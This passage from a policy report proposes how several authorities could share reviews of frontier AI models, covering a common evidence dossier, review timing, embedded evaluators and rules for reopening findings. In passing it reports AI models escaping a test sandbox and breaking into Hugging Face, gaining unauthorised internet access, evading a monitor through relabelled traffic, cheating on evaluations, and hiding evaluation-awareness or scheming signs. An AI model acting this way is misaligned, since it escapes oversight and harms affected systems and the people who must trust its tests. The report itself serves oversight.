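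Authorities would need a common rule for scoring the cases they do catch. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, succeeded in three of ten attacks but used a forbidden shortcut in one of the three. Authority A could count that run as a success and report 30%, count it as a failure and report 20%, or drop it and report 22%.

### Attempts at a common form

The Network has started to agree on how to run and report tests. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) sets out eight points of agreement, based on a December 2025 meeting in San Diego and later work. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they design it, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation. They should also check for serious problems with the results and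 estimate the uncertainty. NIST's announcement of the document, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), called the consensus "preliminary".

The members thought report templates were useful but could not agree on how flexible they should be. They also did not settle which information evaluators should share or whether every test needs a risk model, which describes how the ability being tested could lead to harm.

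The Network's guide to automated tests, completed in July 2026, recommends that evaluators record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact test code, the prompts, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends keeping full logs, including those of any AI judge. To keep tuning separate from scoring, the guide suggests starting with a split of 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, plus a few separate tasks for early experiments.

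In the guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but may use different prompts and settings to get the best performance from each model. This distinction would be especially useful to authorities that share a review, because two authorities could agree on a scoring rule for Heron and still try their own elicitation methods.

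The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Besides interpretation, it leaves out agent tests, safeguard tests and trials with human volunteers, although it says many of its practices also suit agents. Most of the evidence in the two cyber sections comes from agent tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network plans to give agents particular attention next.

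The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft practices for automated benchmarks, which CAISI had released for public comment by February. The draft goes further on agents, covering the software around a model and the closed environment in which it runs. For cheating, the Network refers evaluators to *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman. Guidance on automated benchmarks still wouldn't cover how an authority should report a laboratory trial with volunteers.

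STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, is closer to a form that developers could fill in. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks and includes a short template for what a model report should disclose about them. Readers can use it to check whether a report omits important details, but a complete report can still describe a poor test. Cyberattack evaluations would need their own version.

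### A minimum common dossier

Authorities could begin with a dossier that has a stable core and replaceable annexes. The core would hold information that every review needs, whatever the tests:

| Core section | What it contains | What a second authority could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model identity | Version, date, system prompt, a digital fingerprint of the weights, and any differences from the version for release | Whether both authorities tested the same model |
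| 2. Access conditions | Dates, type of access, safeguards on or off, whether testers could read the model's reasoning, and anything the developer withheld | What the testers could not have found |
| 3. Methods | The purpose of each test, tools, limits, number of attempts, scoring rule, treatment of refusals and cheating, and a human baseline or the reason for not having one | Whether the test suits its purpose and someone else could repeat it |
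| 4. Logs | The result of every attempt at every task, an index of the transcripts, the records of any AI judge, and known faults | Whether the evaluator scored the attempts correctly |
| 5. Claims | Each conclusion, the evidence for it, its limits, and what would overturn it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. A dossier could include it without revealing the weights. A fingerprint would have helped with Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the underlying model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings may still be useful, but readers need to know that they concern a different version.

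Section 4 would solve the ExploitBench problem. For five attempts at each of 41 flaws, it would need a table of 205 rows, each listing the flags the model earned. Any authority could then calculate an average, a best result or a result that excludes suspected cheating. The developer or lead reviewer could keep the transcripts if they were too sensitive to send.

Section 5 could follow a suggestion from France's evaluation institute, summarised by AISI, that evaluators start from the decision their work will inform and work out which results would change it. In Heron's dossier, the first claim might be that the model can break into a small, badly defended network once it has a foothold. The evidence would be three complete attacks in ten attempts, and the stated limit would be that the simulation had no active defenders. The claim would fail if all three successes depended on a fault in the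 simulation.

Each risk area would have its own annex, with the current tests, their version numbers and any special rules. A biology annex could include rules for reporting a trial with volunteers, and a safeguards annex could require a record of the testers' skills and the hours they spent on a jailbreak. One authority could lead on each annex, but every authority would read the core.

The annexes would need frequent replacement. For Astra, OpenAI retired two cyber tests because its models had become too good for them, and Anthropic dropped another for the same reason before it released Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was reporting results for Mythos 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery, a test with 1,829 known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model found 89.6% of them, so this test may soon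 need replacing too. When authorities replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on at least one model so they can still follow the trend. OpenAI did something similar in biology, reporting two retired tests one last time beside their replacements.

Developers that follow the EU code already have to prepare much of the material for sections 1, 3 and 5. They would mainly need to add the results of every attempt and use a common layout. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs a taskforce of the code's signatories, which is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce could test the layout on one past model before anyone used it in a live review.

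### Would a fixed format do more harm than good?

Evaluation methods are changing so quickly that a form written today could soon require the wrong evidence. If authorities had made OpenAI's retired cyber tests compulsory, developers would now be spending time on tests that no longer distinguish between models. Another danger, described in the Network's guide, is that once evaluators decide to automate a test, they may favour abilities that a computer can easily score over the ones they most want to understand.

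This is a good reason not to standardise the tests, but a weaker reason not to standardise the core. Whatever new tests researchers invent, a reader will need to know which model they tested and how many attempts it had. Some fields in the core will still become outdated. For example, a transcript is more informative when a model writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The core could follow a similar schedule, while the authority leading each annex could change its tests at any time.

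Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer could complete all five sections with weak tests and vague claims, and a busy authority might accept the dossier because nothing was missing. The developer might also stop looking for risks that no annex covers. Writing about the Mythos 5.2 card, Thezvi complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. A standard layout would not change that, but requiring a developer to state in advance what would overturn its claim would make it harder to move the threshold afterwards.

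Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are the wrong goal because the technology changes too fast. She proposes a public list of the judgments developers make, which would not prescribe the answers. Such a list would fit the core well. The dossier could require OpenAI to explain why it counts refusals as successes and Anthropic to explain why it had models judge their own attacks, while leaving both companies free to continue these practices.

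The authorities could also reserve part of each review for work outside the form. A lead reviewer might spend a fifth of its time on a test that is not in any annex or known to the developer beforehand. If such tests repeatedly revealed problems missing from the dossier, the authorities would know which annex to rewrite.

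## When would they review a model that keeps changing?

A medicines review begins with a complete dossier on a product that should stay the same until the agencies decide. AI developers, by contrast, test, use and alter a frontier model for months before release and keep altering it afterwards, so two authorities that examine it a few weeks apart may be examining different versions. The authorities would need several review points instead of one, and a rule for deciding which earlier findings still hold after a change.

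### From the training run to later updates

During training, a developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model at a given moment. The developer usually lets its own staff use a promising version first, may then open it to chosen customers, and finally releases it to everyone.

| Stage | What happens | What can change after a test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer plans the data, computing power and dates | Everything, since only forecasts exist |
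| Training | The developer saves and tests checkpoints | Abilities and behaviour |
| Internal use | Staff use the model for practical work, including AI research | Access to the internet, code and company systems; monitoring |
| Limited release | Selected customers use it | Safeguards, which may be looser for vetted users |
| General release | Anyone can use it | Filters, standing instructions and tools |
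| Later updates | The developer trains the model further or adds features | Abilities, tools and safeguards, possibly all at once |

The AI Security Institute suggests retesting a released model when its developer makes a significant change, such as linking it to web search, specialising it for one field or letting customers train it further. Outsiders can also change what an unaltered model can do by publishing better agent software or a new way round its safeguards. These changes don't alter the version number, so an authority that followed only the developer's updates would miss them.

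Authorities could start preparing before there is a model to test. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer could disclose in advance: the expected dates and computing power, the kind of data, the abilities it expects, how it will watch for surprises, and how many weeks its evaluators will have. Governments could check these details against each other, because computing power, data and training time together suggest how capable the model should be. Knowing the dates early would be especially useful in a divided review, because several teams have to be free at once.

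However, developers may regard dates and computing power as commercial secrets. The commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 cover sharing sensitive details with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments or appointed body". For an American model, that could mean the US government alone.

### Why public release can be too late

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An authority that reviewed models only at public release would not yet have reviewed them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside tests have mostly missed such risks because evaluators never see the systems in which the developer uses the model.

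The same happened on a smaller scale in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model still in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Once employees start using a model, they can give it wider internet access and let it into the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure, so the risk can rise even if the model itself stays the same.

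Whether anyone would notice a harmful action depends on the developer's monitoring. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitor ignored it. Testing the model alone could not have found that flaw.

Tests of the finished model can also miss what happened during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, can grow during training and then disappear from view. An authority that received only the last checkpoint would not know to look for such signs.

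The frameworks that developers write to comply with the law only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for EU and Californian rules, applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal models that might evade oversight.

### Testing periods and deadlines

Published testing periods, including the AI Security Institute's, mostly last a few weeks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, so its findings describe the models of that month.

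*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadlines for EU Model Reports. The table compares them with the American access period and OpenAI's own rule.

| Rule | What is due | When | Does the developer have to wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, first Model Report | The report, to the AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market; up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report | No |
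| EU code, updated Model Report | A revised report | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and generally every six months for the most capable models; it must reach the AI Office within five working days of completion | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Access for the government, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model | No, the scheme is voluntary |
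| OpenAI's rule of November 2026 | A safety review | Before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release | Yes, but the answer comes from OpenAI |

The EU deadlines set no review period before release, so a developer can submit its report and release the model on the same day. The AI Office then has to assess a product that people are already using. Updates to the report can be due in less than six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk.

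OpenAI's rule is closer to a series of review points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews of both the model and its safeguards, and says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. A Safety Advisory Group may review the results, and a board committee oversees the process. Authorities could ask for the evidence at the same two points. But this would cover only one developer, and OpenAI could change the rule.

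### Four substitutes for a fixed review point

Authorities could start a review when a model passes a threshold for ability or for the computing power used to train it. Developers know the computing power in advance, so that threshold is easy to apply, but a new tool can make a model more dangerous without any more training. Ability thresholds are closer to the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

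OpenAI used the second limit in August 2026, when it judged that Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattack and paused a significant number of related research tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was already rewriting the framework, so the next model may face a different limit. Charnock and colleagues note that many triggers are visible only inside the company, and that some, such as a serious incident, may come after the harm.

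Reviews at set intervals depend less on a developer's judgment. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year. If a developer is equally likely to make a change on any day, reviewers will find it three months later on average with six-monthly reviews, and about six weeks later with quarterly ones. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of its Mythos model between June and November 2026, so a six-monthly review could have missed a version. A developer that knows the review date also has time to tidy its records.

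Developers could instead submit evidence as they produce it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Authorities could read these documents months before the model's release.

Rolling submission means reviewing a text that is still changing. METR (2026) did this with a section of Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected in the public version. It also promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion. But reviewers may spend weeks on a version that the developer later drops.

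Finally, evaluators could work inside the company. They can watch a model develop and investigate when something looks wrong, so they do not have to choose a review date in advance. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They compare this arrangement with American nuclear regulation, which places at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

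| Substitute | Main advantage | Main weakness | Use in a shared review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Directs scarce staff to important changes | The developer often sees the trigger first and may not report it | Tells all authorities when to start |
| Set intervals | Everyone can plan | Misses changes between dates | Catches changes that no trigger covered |
| Rolling submission | Gives reviewers an early start | Some of the evidence becomes outdated | Gives second readers more time |
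| Evaluators inside companies | They can see changes as they happen | Few people can do it, and they may grow close to the company | Confirms that developers report triggers |

No single substitute is enough. The most practical combination is probably a set of triggers, a regular review to catch what the triggers miss, and evaluators inside the company who can confirm that a trigger has occurred.

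### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic gave METR access comparable to an employee's in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. The terms in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the OpenAI agreements at length.

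| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with desks, company computers and access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
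| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, test records and monitoring records | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | Cannot publish results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers | Reports mainly to those researchers |

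Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them, and METR may dispute the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker protections. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

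In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access like an employee's, but the company's agreements fall short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the research teams' members and can choose which staff they speak to. Thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

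These evaluators work for private organisations, and the developers choose them. The published terms cover what they may tell the public, not whether AISI or the AI Office may see unpublished findings. Authorities could ask developers to add a duty to the agreements requiring the embedded team to notify every authority in the review on the same day it sees a change that meets an agreed trigger. The team could report that the trigger had been met without revealing trade secrets.

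The European Commission has begun to consider how embedded evaluation should work. On 27 November the AI Office announced an online workshop for January 2027. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluations should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, what access evaluators need, who should grade them, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for access or reporting, although Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

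### An early review of an unfinished reactor

Nuclear regulators have already reviewed a design together before it was finished. In 2022 the French regulator and its Finnish and Czech counterparts began a joint early review of NUWARD, a small reactor planned by the energy company EDF. EDF had not applied to build it in any of the three countries, so there was no licence to grant or refuse. The regulators examined selected subjects, including the general safety goals, cooling systems that work without pumps, and the plan to put two reactors in one plant.

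The regulators could compare their rules, form common views on these subjects and tell EDF early what evidence it still had to produce. They could not agree on one set of requirements, because each must apply its own national law, and they could not promise that the finished reactor would get a licence. A design choice that satisfied one regulator might therefore need changes in another country.

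In 2024 EDF dropped much of the design in favour of more proven technology. Detailed findings about the old design lost much of their value, but the regulators still knew how their requirements differed. The same would probably happen with early reviews of AI models. Authorities could use a checkpoint to agree on test methods, the evidence they expect and the results that would worry them. They could leave firm conclusions about the model's abilities until they have a later version.

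### Three authorities, three versions

The earlier examples assumed that all three authorities tested the same Heron, the imaginary model. Suppose instead that the developer keeps working on it during the four weeks before release:

| Day | What the developer does | What the authorities find |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | Gives Authority A a checkpoint, Heron-a, with safeguards off | Heron-a completes the simulated attack in three of ten attempts |
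| −21 | Trains the model further on software tasks and gives Authority B the result, Heron-b | Heron-b helps novices in biology little more than a search engine does |
| −7 | Trains it to refuse more requests, adds filters and gives Authority C the result, Heron-c | Testers bypass the safeguards in eleven hours |
| 0 | Releases Heron-c with web search | No authority has tested this combination |
| +45 | Lets Heron direct 20 copies of itself | No authority has tested this either |

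Authority A's warning still holds, because further training on software is unlikely to have removed Heron's ability to break into a small network and may have strengthened it. The success rate of 30% no longer holds, but A can check it with a small number of tests. Suppose the true rate was 30% and A repeats the test 20 times on Heron-c with safeguards off. If A raises an alarm at ten or more successes, it has an 87% chance of detecting a doubled rate and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. With ten attempts and an alarm at six or more successes, the chance of detecting a doubled rate falls to 63%.

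Authority B's result is more fragile because it is a negative finding. Heron-b had no web search, and a model that can find and explain scientific papers might help a novice more. B has no time for another trial with volunteers, but it could run a quick automated biology test on Heron-b and on the released product, again with safeguards off. If the scores are similar, the trial result can stand for now. If the released product scores higher, B should withdraw its reassurance until it knows more.

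Authority C tested the released model and filters, so its figure of eleven hours still applies on day 0, although web search may have created a new way to attack the model. The figure becomes outdated as soon as the developer blocks the attack. C can then rerun the attack in minutes and try variations, because the fix may block only the exact prompt that C reported.

Findings about behaviour carry over least well from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests, so a situation that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. If Heron-c behaves better than Heron-a in the same test, that may only be because it recognised the test.

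All these comparisons require the older versions, so the developer should keep Heron-a and Heron-b available until the review ends. Each authority should run the same few tasks on whichever version it receives.

### When does a change reopen the assessment?

The dossier proposed earlier requires each claim to state what would overturn it, and a rule can start from there. Suppose the three authorities agree that they would change their assessment if Heron completed the simulated attack in more than half of its attempts. A change should reopen the finding if it could plausibly push the success rate past 50%, after allowing for uncertainty in the original test. In symbols, the authorities reopen the finding when

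*u* + *d* ≥ *L*

where *u* is the highest success rate consistent with the original test, *d* is the most that all changes since that test could plausibly have added, and *L* is the level that would change the conclusion.

With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 60%. The top of that range is already above 50%, so the authorities need more evidence before they consider any change. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 22% to 40%, which leaves a margin of ten percentage points below 50%. The finding still holds if web search could add at most five points, but not if 20 copies working together could add 15.

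The rule counts changes from the last version an authority tested, because otherwise a developer could make many small updates without ever reopening a finding. Two updates that might each add five points would together use up the whole margin. Authorities can estimate *d* by running a short test before and after the change, or from the same tool's effect on another model. If they have no basis for an estimate, they should reopen the finding.

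Many findings have no single number, so the authorities would also need a list of changes and the findings that each one affects:

| Change | What to reopen or check |
|---|---|
| Further training | Reassuring findings about abilities, and all findings about behaviour and safeguards |
| New tools, longer tasks or more copies working together | Reassuring findings about abilities; safeguards if the tool offers a new way in |
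| New filters or standing instructions | Findings about safeguards |
| Wider access, for example from staff to the public | The judgment of who could cause harm, but not the test scores |
| A new jailbreak or agent technique from outside | The safeguard or ability findings it affects |
| A serious incident or a fault discovered in a test | Every finding that relied on the failed control or test |
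| No review for six months | A short check of the main findings |

A new filter would therefore send Heron back to Authority C without making A and B repeat their work. Similarly, according to Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU code does not require a developer to use outside evaluators for a model already shown to be comparably safe. Authorities should ask which version that evidence came from and what has changed since.

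The developer should log every change, even those it considers trivial, because it has an interest in calling changes small. The lead reviewer for each risk area would then decide which findings to reopen. A second reader that disagrees should be able to reopen a finding for its own country without waiting for the others.
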